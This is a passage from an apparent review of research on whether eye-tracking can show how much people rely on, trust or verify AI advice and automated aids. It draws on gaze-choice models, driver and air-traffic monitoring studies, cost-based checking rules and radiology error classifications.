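In a practice round without the AI, people got 99% of the squares right when they saw the puzzle from above but only 49% when they saw it from below. They could have scored about 50% from below by leaving the grid untouched, because seven of the 16 squares should stay blank and the experiment had already filled in one. With the high-accuracy AI, they got 98% right from below, so the advice evidently shaped many of those answers. Each person did only one practice puzzle per view, but the gap is very large. Dwell share still had the same weak correlation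 with agreement in both views, even though people needed the advice from below and hardly needed it from above.

Self-reported reliance is the better evidence for a link between looking at the advice and relying on it, but people may judge how much they relied on the advice partly by remembering how much they looked at it. The correlation would then show that people know where they looked, and would be weaker evidence of what shaped their answers.

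Cao and Huang suggest that trust had no such link because reliance is how much the advice contributed to an answer, while trust is how willing someone is to use it. It is also possible that some people looked at the advice because they trusted it and others because they doubted it. If both happened about equally often, the correlation would be near zero even though trust affected how long everyone looked at it.

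*Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance* (Cao, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports that a gaze-based model could assess reliance halfway through a task, including for new users. Such a model can make useful predictions without showing why people looked at the advice.

### Looking in order to check

At the end of the experiment, Cao and Huang asked participants how they had solved the puzzles. Twenty-four mentioned the AI, and 18 of them described verifying its advice by doing the puzzle themselves first and then comparing their answer with the AI's.

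The timing of their gaze fits this account for the easier view. When people worked out the view from above, the advice had a dwell share of only 0.09 in the first half of the time after it appeared and about 0.17 in the second half. They seem to have finished their own answer and then looked at the advice. When they worked out the view from below, the share was 0.17 in both halves, so they turned to the advice as soon as they could. The shares were the same in the second half, although people were probably checking their answers for the view from above and getting help with the view from below.

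People described what they did after ten puzzles, so their descriptions are imperfect evidence of what they did in each one. Some may also have wanted to seem independent. But the descriptions are consistent with the timing and with how well people did alone on the easier view.

Other research also suggests that spending more time on the AI's output does not necessarily mean relying on it more. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), which measured reading time without eye-tracking, found that people who tend to leave decisions to others relied on the AI more but spent less time reading its explanations, while more vigilant decision-makers spent longer on them. In a study of intensive care, doctors looked more at unsafe advice than at safe advice. In monitoring tasks, researchers often treat less looking as the sign of reliance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied one such task, drone monitoring,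 in *RelEYEance* and argued that people's final decisions don't always show whether they verified the AI's messages.

The stakes should matter too, since people have more reason to check advice when a mistake would have serious consequences. Cao and Huang's participants had little to lose. They received a $10 gift card, with an extra $5 for the top 5% of performers, and Cao and Huang acknowledge that people might behave differently in a critical task. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025) examined this question in an eye-tracking experiment with 35 people. If people look longer at the advice when the stakes are higher, that would not show that they trust it more.

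### Why looking might lead to choosing

Research on how people choose between things they like gave Cao and Huang reasons to expect a positive link. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (Shimojo, Simion and colleagues, 2003), people saw two faces and chose the more attractive one. They looked at both equally at first, but in roughly the last second before choosing, their gaze shifted towards the face they were about to pick. When the choice was difficult, they were looking at that face about 83% of the time by the end.

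Shimojo and colleagues called this the gaze cascade. They proposed that looking at a face makes people like it more, and liking it makes them look at it more, until a slight early preference becomes a choice. Only five people did each version of the task. The shift was weaker when people judged which face was rounder. Glaholt and Reingold (2009) later found that people also look more at the picture they are about to choose when asked which one is most unusual, so the late shift may have more to do with choosing in general than with liking.

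*Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) turned a similar idea into a mathematical model, now known as the attentional drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between two snacks gradually builds up a preference, and the snack they are looking at has an advantage.

The preference at time t is a number Vₜ, which starts at 0. The person chooses the left snack if it reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. Every millisecond, it changes by one of two rules:

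Looking left: Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + d(r_left − θ r_right) + εₜ

Looking right: Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ − d(r_right − θ r_left) + εₜ

Here r_left and r_right are the values of the two snacks to this person, d sets the speed, and εₜ is random noise. The discount θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the person gives the snack they aren't looking at. That snack counts in full if θ is 1, so gaze makes no difference, and doesn't count at all if θ is 0.

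Suppose the left snack is worth 4, the right snack is worth 5, and θ is 0.3. While the person looks at the left snack, their preference drifts towards it at a rate of 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. While they look at the right snack, it drifts towards that one at a rate of 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8. If the left snack gets a share g of the gaze, the two pulls balance when

2.5g = 3.8(1 − g), so g = 3.8/6.3 = 0.603

The person therefore tends to choose the worse snack once they spend more than about 60% of their looking time on it. Individual choices are much less predictable because the preference also varies randomly. With the speed and noise that Krajbich and colleagues estimated, a second of looking at the worse snack moves the preference towards it by 0.5 on average, but the noise over that second has a standard deviation of about 0.63.

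The value of 0.3 comes from an experiment in which 39 students who had not eaten for three hours rated snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. It was the best fit to all the students' choices combined. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted each student separately, the average was 0.52, which would raise the break-even point in the example to about 68%. The students were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at longer, even after the analysis accounted for how much they liked each one. They were also more likely to choose the snack they looked at last.

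### Is advice like a snack?

The model describes a choice between two competing options, each in its own place on the screen. The advice and the evidence don't compete in this way. Someone who reads a hotel review after seeing the label "fake" may find good reasons to agree with the label. Time spent on the evidence would then push them towards the advice, which the model does not account for. Cao and Huang's display fits the model better because it contained two competing answers, the AI's grid and the participant's, but it also contained the picture people could use to judge both.

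Advice can also become less convincing as people look at it. Krajbich and colleagues left out any snacks that a student disliked, so the ratings in their experiment were all neutral or positive. Suppose someone's own answer seems worth 3 and the advice seems worth −2 because it contains an obvious mistake. By the same rule, looking at the advice changes the preference for it by −2 − 0.3 × 3 = −2.9, so every further look lowers the preference for it. Armel and Rangel (2008) found a similar effect with food: people offered more for pleasant items when they considered them for longer, and less for unpleasant ones. A model of this kind therefore predicts that longer looks will make good advice more persuasive and bad advice less so, if people can tell which is which.

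*Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that people were more likely to choose an option they looked at more, and that gaze amplified signals in the frontal cortex that track the value accumulated for an option. These signals help explain how looking could affect a choice between valued options, but they also don't show what a person is doing when they look at a recommendation that may be wrong.

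### What causes what?

Even a strong correlation between looking and agreement could arise in several ways:

- Looking produces agreement. The longer people look at the advice, the better it seems to them, as in the gaze cascade.
- Agreement produces looking. Someone who has already decided to use the AI's answer has to look at its grid again and again to copy the colours.
- Difficulty produces both. Someone who can't solve the puzzle looks at the advice for help and ends up adopting more of it.

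Cao and Huang interpret their result as a cascade, but copying or puzzle difficulty would produce the same correlation. People looked at the advice more when the puzzles were harder, with an average dwell share of 0.17 for puzzles seen from below and 0.13 for those seen from above. Analysing the two views separately removes this overall difference, but difficulty still varies within each view, because some people are better at mental rotation than others and some puzzles seen from below are harder than others. Uncertainty is also a good reason to look. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* calculates that the best strategy is to look at options that seem both valuable and uncertain.

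Krajbich and colleagues tested a version of their model in which people looked longer at options they preferred, but looking did not affect preference. This version could reproduce the link between looking time and choice, but only by generating more fixations than people made. They took this as evidence for their original model, but warned that their data could not establish that looking affects choice, because that requires an experiment that influences where people look or for how long.

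### Experiments that steer gaze

Shimojo and colleagues showed people two faces alternately on the left and right of a screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. People had to move their eyes to follow the faces. After six repetitions, they preferred the face they had seen for longer in 59.0% of cases, and after 12 repetitions in 59.2%. When they kept their eyes still and the faces appeared for the same 900 and 300 milliseconds, there was no significant preference. This suggests that moving the eyes to a face contributes to preferring it, and that seeing it for longer is not enough.

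The same manipulation had no significant effect when people chose the rounder face (51.8%). Judging advice is more like this task than like choosing an attractive face, because advice is usually right or wrong regardless of what the person likes. This comparison is tentative because only ten people did the roundness version, and some later attempts to change preferences by steering gaze have failed.

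In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues let people look where they liked but controlled when they had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two possible answers. The computer had secretly picked one answer at random as the target. It asked for a decision as soon as the person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250. People chose the target in 58.2% of trials in one experiment and 55.4% in another, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

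Newell and Le Pelley (2018) argued that excluding trials that timed out could explain this result. A trial timed out if the person did not look at both answers for long enough within three seconds. Suppose a person already prefers the target in 50 of 100 trials and the other answer in the other 50. In ten of the trials where they prefer the other answer, they barely glance at the target, so those trials time out. They then choose the target in 50 of the remaining 90 trials, or 55.6%, even though the timing has not changed any of their answers. In their own version of the experiment, Newell and Le Pelley found a bias in some perceptual judgments but none in moral ones.

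*Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) reports a successful replication with a revised set of statements, along with a drift-diffusion simulation of how the timing of the prompt could bias an answer. Spivey also co-wrote the 2015 paper, so the replication was not fully independent, and the effect on moral choices remains in dispute. Even if the effect is real, it comes partly from prompting people while they are leaning towards the target, when they might have leaned back a second later.

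The results also show a problem with dwell share, which ignores the order in which people look at the answers. In the experiment with the 58.2% result, the answer people looked at last predicted their choice better than the extra time they spent on one answer (odds ratios of 3.9 and 2.5). In the other, only the last look was a significant predictor. But a last look at AI advice is hard to interpret too, because people who solve a puzzle themselves and then compare answers will often look at the advice last.

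An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying how long AI advice stays on the screen and making some of it wrong. If looking itself makes advice more persuasive, people who see it for longer should follow both right and wrong advice more often. If they use the extra time to check the advice, they should follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often.

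## Does looking less at the evidence mean the user has deferred?

Cao and Huang measured how long people looked at the advice. An older line of research on drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers measures how often people look at the evidence, and treats infrequent checking as a sign of trust. In an automated car, for instance, the road is the evidence, and a driver who never looks up from a phone has deferred to the car. Several experiments have found that people check an automated system less when they trust it more, though checking a reliable system less can also be sensible.

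### Drivers who trust the car look at the road less

Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep your scanners peeled*, studied 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they did a visual task, and the researchers recorded how often they looked away from the task to monitor the car. Drivers who reported more trust tended to monitor the car less often. Monitoring decreased as trust increased over the session, though boredom or growing absorption in the visual task could also have reduced it.

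A sample of 35 is too small to show how strong such a link is. If a study of this size found a correlation of −.40, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.65 to −.08, so the link could be anywhere from strong to negligible. Even a true correlation of −.40 would leave 84% of the variation in monitoring unexplained, so a researcher could not reliably tell from one driver's glances how much that driver trusted the car.

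*How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour* (Manchon, Bueno and Navarro, 2022) compared the 20 drivers who trusted automated driving most with the 20 who trusted it least, out of 90 people who answered a questionnaire. The simulated car drove along a motorway at 130 km/h, and the drivers were free to read, text or play games on a tablet. The trustful group spent less time monitoring the road and more time on other activities. Trust increased in both groups.

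Choosing people from the two extremes makes the link look stronger than it would in an ordinary sample. The groups also differed in gender: 14 of the 20 trustful drivers were men, and 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women. If men and women watch the road differently for some other reason, that difference would look like an effect of trust. One of the questionnaire's nine items asked whether people could confidently focus on other activities rather than monitor the driving environment, so the trust score partly measured willingness to look away.

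In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019) at the University of Twente recorded drivers' skin conductance as well as their gaze. Skin conductance increases with sweating, and therefore with arousal. Drivers who reported more trust looked at the road less, paid more attention to another task and had lower skin conductance. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted self-reported trust better than either did alone.

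Skin conductance could help distinguish a driver who looks away from the road because they feel safe from one who looks away because the task on the tablet is demanding. But a demanding task can also cause arousal, so the measure doesn't isolate trust. Adding a second measure usually improves a model's fit to the data used to build it, so researchers need to test the combined model on new drivers.

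The car's behaviour can also affect trust and gaze separately. In *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018), a thesis from the same university, one group's car drove perfectly and another's drove poorly. Someone in a car that drives poorly has reason to watch the road and to give the car a low trust rating. Pooling the two groups could therefore produce a correlation between trust and monitoring even if, within each group, people who trusted the car less did not watch the road more.

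### Watching several displays

Researchers can set the reliability of the automation in experiments where people monitor several displays. In *Eye Tracking* (Lu and Sarter, 2019), people watched six video feeds from simulated drones and looked for targets with the help of automation that was 95% reliable in one condition and 50% reliable in the other. Some people received information about its reliability beforehand. People looked at the less reliable automation more often and for longer. The advance information could also affect their trust and how they searched, including how far their eyes moved between fixations.

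People don't always adjust their looking this way. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people supervised three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Although the less reliable displays warranted more checking, people divided their attention about equally among the three for the whole experiment. They also detected failures at a similar rate on each. The paper attributes this to people forming one level of trust for the system as a whole. The differences in reliability were also smaller than in Lu and Sarter's experiment, so they may have been harder to notice.

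The participants were about 2.5 times as likely to overlook a miss, where the automation failed to report something, as a false alarm. After a false alarm, people know where to look, but they can catch a miss only if they check the evidence unprompted. *Near-Perfect Automation* reports a similar difference with a system that made only two errors in 40 minutes. Of 73 people watching three search feeds, 67% correctly identified the false alarm and 34% the miss.

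Professionals can also overlook what an automated aid has missed. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts (two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict with it than without it. They may have searched the radar display less because they expected a warning. The missed conflict alone doesn't prove this, because a controller can also look at two aircraft and misjudge their paths.

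Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, investigated cases in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 where aircraft came too close even though the detection tool worked as designed. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off between searching for conflicts themselves and examining the potential conflicts the tool presents. A controller who searches less may therefore be spending that time verifying the tool's warnings. Such a controller would not be deferring to the tool on the conflicts it reports, but would depend more on it not to miss any.

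### How much checking is warranted?

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) criticized researchers for inferring complacency from missed failures and infrequent looks alone. They argued that an operator is complacent only if they check less than an ideal operator would in the same situation, so researchers must first calculate how much the ideal operator would check.

Even an ideal operator will miss some failures because they can look at only one place at a time. Suppose an operator watches six equally important displays and needs one second to read each. A fault appears on one of them for three seconds. The operator can read only three displays in that time, so the chance of catching the fault is one in two, however alert they are.

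For a single decision, we can work out whether checking is worthwhile by comparing the expected costs. Let r be the AI's reliability, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of checking. Someone who doesn't check has an expected loss of (1 − r) × L. Someone who checks pays c and still suffers the loss if the AI is wrong and the check fails to reveal it, so their expected cost is c + (1 − r) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

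(1 − r) × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs 1 unit of time or effort:

| Situation | r | d | L | Expected benefit of checking | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable AI | 0.95 | 1 | 50 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Very reliable AI | 0.99 | 1 | 50 | 0.5 | No |
| Very reliable AI, more serious error | 0.99 | 1 | 500 | 5 | Yes |
| Fairly reliable AI, user who seldom spots errors | 0.95 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.75 | No |

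With d = 1 and L = 50, the break-even reliability is 98%. A person who stops checking when the AI improves from 95% to 99% has therefore made a sensible adjustment, even though an eye recording would show that they no longer look at the evidence. The person in the last row has deferred, but checking more would not help them much because they lack the knowledge to find the mistake. They would do better to learn how to spot errors or to ask a colleague.

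The rule assumes that checking never leads someone to reject correct advice. If checking causes this mistake with probability f, and the mistake also carries a loss of L, we must subtract r × f × L from the benefit. For the fairly reliable AI in the first row, a 2% chance of the mistake reduces the benefit from 2.5 to 1.55, so checking is still worthwhile. A 4% chance reduces it to 0.6, so checking is no longer worthwhile.

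Trust affects the rule through r, because people don't know the AI's true reliability and have to act on the reliability they expect. If the AI is right 95% of the time but a user thinks it is right 99% of the time, they will skip checks they should make. But two people who expect the same reliability may still check at different rates because one is busier, more skilled or more worried about the consequences of a mistake. How often people check can therefore indicate how much they trust the AI only if these other factors are about equal. A simulator experiment makes some of them equal by giving everyone the same car, road and task, which may be why driving studies find the link between trust and checking. In ordinary work, these factors vary between people and between cases.

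By the same rule, the trustful drivers' behaviour in the driving study shows that they were comfortable looking away, but not that they were complacent. Manchon and colleagues told participants that the automated system could handle the driving, and did not let them take control. They could not have prevented an accident even if they had noticed an error, so they had little practical reason to watch the road. In the drone experiment, the automation that was 50% reliable made ten times as many errors as the automation that was 95% reliable. People using the less reliable automation were right to look more, whether they did so because they trusted it less or because they saw more mistakes.

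### Testing for complacency

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) applied a standard of this kind to monitoring in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Participants in a flight simulation had several tasks to do at once, one of which was automated. Earlier work had found that people monitored the automated task poorly when its reliability was constant and high, and had attributed this to complacency. An eye recording can show how often each person looked at the automated task, but not how often they should have.

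Their model therefore assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention and defines the best strategy as the one with the lowest cost. The researcher can then compare where a person looks with that strategy. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable used a higher-cost monitoring strategy, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this was inconsistent with complacency explaining their poor performance.

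The improvement is evidence against people gradually relaxing as the automation kept working, because that should have made their monitoring less efficient. But a person can improve and still check less often than an ideal operator would, which is complacency by Moray and Inagaki's definition. Monitoring can also be inefficient because a person looks too often. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know whether each person looked more or less often than the best strategy required.

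The best strategy in the model was also the same regardless of the automation's reliability, which seems to contradict the rule for single decisions. The two results can be consistent if the loss from a failure is large enough. With d = 1, L = 50 and c = 1, the expected benefit of checking is 10 at 80% reliability and 2.5 at 95%, both above c, so an ideal operator would check in either case. If they also have to catch each failure within a fixed time, that time limit determines how often they need to look. Reliability would matter only once it was so high that checking was no longer worth the effort.

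These results depend on the penalties the researcher puts into the model. In a flight simulation, the experimenter can set the penalty for a missed failure. In a hospital or an office, people may reasonably disagree about how many minutes a specialist should spend to prevent one error, and they would then disagree about who is complacent.

### Predicting gaze without trust

Models of visual attention can explain much of where people look without mentioning trust. One of the best known is SEEV, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed to predict how pilots divide their attention among displays. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, the attention that an area attracts is

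A = sS − fF + xX + vV

S is how much the area stands out, F is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, X is how often the person expects new information there, and V is how much that information matters to the task. The lowercase letters are their weights.

Suppose that all the weights are 1, and that an AI's advice and the evidence appear side by side:

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attention |
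|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Evidence moved to another tab | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If people look at each area in proportion to its score, the evidence gets half of their attention when the two areas are side by side, and 3/8 when a designer moves the evidence to another tab. The numbers are invented, but they show how someone who had only the dwell shares could mistake a change in layout for an increase in trust.

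Trust can still affect gaze in this model. A driver who trusts the car expects fewer problems on the road, which lowers expectancy, and so looks at the road less. But expectancy also depends on how fast things change. In the 1960s, John Senders asked people to monitor dials with pointers that moved at different speeds, and argued that they needed to look at each dial at least twice per cycle of its fastest movement. If that cycle takes ten seconds, they need to look at least every five seconds. If it takes a minute, every 30 seconds is enough. An operator may therefore look at the slower dial less often without trusting it more.

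A fast pointer may also attract attention because people notice its movement in the corner of their eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, replicated Senders's experiments but added a gaze-contingent window, which moves with the eyes and limits peripheral vision. With movement elsewhere hidden, a preference for the fast dials would have to come mainly from what people had learned to expect.

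Another way to judge whether someone is monitoring a system properly is to compare where they look with where they look when doing the task themselves. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, had people alternate between steering a simulated car around a track and letting it steer itself. When they steered, they typically looked at a point the car would reach in 2.0 seconds. That rose to 2.17 seconds when the car repeated their own earlier steering, and 2.22 seconds when it followed a standard recording. They also tracked points along the road in much the same way whether or not they were steering.

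Mole and colleagues suggest that large departures from normal gaze could indicate that a driver isn't monitoring the car closely. Using this baseline avoids having to assign a weight to each error. But the participants had to keep their hands on the wheel, ready to take over, and the track was an empty field with little else to look at, so the similarity to normal gaze may not hold for someone with a phone. The eyes may also follow a moving road partly by reflex, so normal gaze doesn't prove that the driver is ready to intervene.

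### From monitoring to single decisions

Research on monitoring is relevant to AI advice because attention can fail in similar ways in both. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, describes complacency and automation bias as different but overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part. If an operator doesn't look at the radar because no warning has sounded, and a doctor doesn't study a scan because the AI has called it normal, both may miss something for the same reason.

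Monitoring tasks give researchers many more chances to measure how often a person checks than single judgments do. A driver may look at the road hundreds of times during a session, so a change from ten looks a minute to five is easy to detect. Someone judging a hotel review may read it once, so the number of looks is not very informative. The researcher instead has to find out whether the person looked at the evidence at all, and whether they looked at the parts that could reveal an error.

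The order of events also matters more when people judge a review than when they monitor a road. Drivers can't rely on memory to check a road because it keeps changing. But the text of a review stays the same, so someone who reads it before the AI's label appears can check the label against it from memory. An analysis that starts when the label appears would wrongly record that this person did not verify it, which is a particular risk in decide-first experiments.

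Measuring how long people look at the evidence without the AI gives a useful baseline, but the comparison needs careful interpretation. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to find an answer in a long contract alone, but looks at the contract for only four seconds when an AI gives the answer and names the clause. They may have deferred, or they may have gone straight to the clause and confirmed that the AI was right. Checking an answer is often quicker than finding it, so good advice can save people time looking at the evidence.

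Deference is clearest when a person had no chance to see the evidence earlier and the recording is good enough to show that they never looked at it. Even then, whether they were wrong to defer depends on the checking rule, which applies to each case separately because an AI may be much more reliable on some cases than on others.

Suppose an AI advises on 100 scans and is wrong about four of the 20 blurry ones and one of the 80 clear ones. With d = 1, L = 50 and c = 1, the expected benefit of checking is 0.2 × 50 = 10 for a blurry scan, which is more than c, and 0.0125 × 50 = 0.625 for a clear one, which is less. The best strategy is therefore to check the 20 blurry scans and accept the advice on the rest, which catches four of the five errors. A user who checks 20 scans at random would catch one error on average. Both users look at the evidence in 20% of cases, so a researcher can tell them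 apart only by recording which scans they checked.

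## Can people look at the evidence without taking it in?

A record of which scans a user checked is useful only if the user took in what the scans showed. The eye-mind assumption, that people process what they fixate on, fails often enough to matter here. In experiments, radiologists, pilots and engineering students have failed to notice or act on things they had just looked at or opened on a screen. People can also check advice without looking at the evidence again, so an eye recording can overstate or understate how much checking they did.

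### The gorilla in the lung scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists scrolled through cross-sections of the lungs in CT scans, looking for nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at its location. At least three-quarters of the radiologists who looked there therefore missed the gorilla.

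People can fail to notice something in plain view while their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. But a gorilla inserted in a lung scan has no bearing on whether the patient has nodules, and ignoring it may be part of searching well. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a fingerprint. They thought this was probably a sign of expertise, because experts filter out what is irrelevant to the match.

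The radiologists' result shows that people can fixate on something without noticing it, but not how often they miss what they are looking for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the phenomenon in radiology, some of which used unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. The most relevant cases for AI advice are those in which people look at information that should make them stop and intervene.

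### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a simulator. During the cruise, the researchers put the autopilot into a mode that would keep the plane at its current altitude when it was due to start descending, and the display showed the name of that mode. According to Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, four pilots made sure the plane was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 fixated the name of the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

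These nine pilots may not have registered which mode they were looking at, or they may have registered it without knowing what it would do. Many of the pilots whose plane failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why, which fits both explanations. The researchers also asked the pilots how each mode behaves, to find out whether they knew enough to act on what they saw. Someone checking an AI's summary against a contract clause can fail in the same two ways, by reading the clause inattentively or by not knowing what a legal term means.

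### Students who opened the data

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied a situation closer to that of a person checking advice. They trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The readings were hidden until a student clicked on them, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers measured inspection by these clicks and did not use eye-tracking.

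In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned everyone that the aid was not perfect. Eleven of these students had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. The readings were clear enough, since 13 of 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Students who caught the mistake spent more time per reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace.

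The second experiment tested whether the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had taken in the readings. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven of 88 students followed the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed.
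- One had opened them all, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Of the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, but clicks don't show whether the students looked at the readings they opened. The students also had to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so some may have opened a reading and turned to something else. An eye tracker could have shown whether they looked. The comparison of recall is also hard to interpret, because noticing a contradiction makes the reading more memorable. Some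 students who followed the aid may have read the value correctly and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis.

### Automation bias as a problem of attention

These results extend an account from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which attributes complacency and much of automation bias to where people direct their attention. Complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. On this account, when people follow wrong advice, it is usually because they paid little attention to the contradictory evidence, and less often because they weighed it and preferred the advice.

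The account also explains how inattentive checking could develop. Each time the advice is right, a careless check works as well as a careful one, so people have little reason to keep checking carefully. A single failure can reverse this. In the second experiment, two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail at the start of the session followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

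In the longer sessions, students who saw the aid fail early trusted it less at first, and their trust then slowly rose as it gave correct diagnoses. But they went on opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure, so their clicks would not have shown that their trust was returning.

### Missed lesions and how long people look at them

Radiology has an older way to separate failures to look from failures to take in, which relies on gaze alone. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, and sorted the nodules they missed by how long they had looked at them. Brunyé and colleagues give the criteria and results:

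| Type of error | Gaze within 2.8 degrees of the missed nodule | Usual interpretation | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None | The radiologist never found the spot | About 30% |
| Recognition | Less than 600 milliseconds | The radiologist did not distinguish the nodule from its background | About 25% |
| Decision | More than 600 milliseconds | The radiologist noticed something but judged that it was not a nodule | About 45% |

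About 70% of the missed nodules had therefore been close to the centre of gaze at some point. The classification is useful because different errors need different remedies. Pointing to the spot could prevent a search error, but a radiologist who has already examined and dismissed it needs a reason to reconsider.

The three classes resemble the three groups of students who followed the wrong diagnosis. Some had not opened the data, some had opened it without taking it in, and one had discounted it. But Manzey and colleagues separated the last two groups by asking people what they had seen, whereas Kundel and colleagues separated the corresponding classes by how long people had looked. The students spent several seconds on each reading they opened. If they were looking at it throughout, a 600-millisecond rule would have classed all the complete checks as decision errors, including those of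 the four students who could not say what they had seen.

The threshold is a convention because no known change in the mind happens at 600 milliseconds. Suppose a radiologist misses five nodules after looking at them for 0, 250, 550, 700 and 1,300 milliseconds. A threshold of 600 gives one search error, two recognition errors and two decision errors. Raising it to 1,000 turns one of the decision errors into a recognition error. In *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, Nodine and Mello-Thoms used a dwell time of 1,000 milliseconds, which was associated with finding true lesions among specialists but not among trainees. A threshold that works for one group may therefore misclassify another group's errors.

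Brunyé and colleagues also describe a follow-up to the 1978 study, in which looking for more than 300 milliseconds made decisions more accurate but did not improve recognition. This supports the idea of two stages, though with a different boundary between them. *Detection or decision errors?*, a study of lung cancers missed on chest X-rays, found that radiologists looked at missed lesions for more than three times the minimum thought necessary for detection, and concludes that most of the errors were failures of decision. That conclusion depends on the assumed minimum, because radiologists might also look for a long time at a faint shape without making it out.

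The distance limit is also a choice. At 65 cm from the screen, the 2.8-degree limit is about 3.2 cm, well beyond the area that people see most sharply. A radiologist studying a rib 3 cm from the nodule would count as having looked at the nodule. A narrower limit would reclassify some recognition and decision errors as search errors.

### Verifying without a fresh look

People can also attend to something without moving their eyes to it, which psychologists call covert attention. Mumaw and Billman note that pilots can use the edge of their vision to pick up how fast their airspeed is changing, or the larger movements of the other pilot. They often look over when they notice something important, but the recording doesn't show what prompted the look. Peripheral vision helps much less with text, and someone who never looked at a paragraph can't have read it out of the corner of their eye.

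Experienced readers of medical images can form a first judgement almost at once. Brunyé and colleagues describe a model by Kundel and others in which experts are likely to detect a cancer on a mammogram from their overall impression of it, before their eyes start to search. This led Kundel and Nodine to revise their earlier view that search always comes before recognition. An expert might therefore reject an AI's "normal" reading after one or two fixations, while a beginner would need to examine the whole image.

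People can also check an AI's answer against something they learned or decided earlier. In Cao and Huang's experiment, people who had solved the block puzzle before seeing the AI's grid needed to look at the grid to check it, but not at the picture again. A user who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject the claim that it is Sydney without opening the linked source.

### Can other measures show what people took in?

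Fixation duration is most informative when researchers compare each person with themselves. If someone slows down only when the evidence contradicts the advice, they have probably registered the conflict, as the students who caught the wrong diagnosis seem to have done. The comparison is fair only if the evidence is equally hard to read in both cases. Researchers can ensure this by pairing the same evidence with correct advice for some people and wrong advice for others. A person who does not slow down may still have understood the evidence and quickly dismissed it.

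Fixation durations are harder to interpret without such a comparison. Mumaw and Billman cite work suggesting that short fixations may indicate a skilled pilot, who needs less time to read an instrument. They also cite work that treats fixations longer than 240 milliseconds as a sign of deeper processing.

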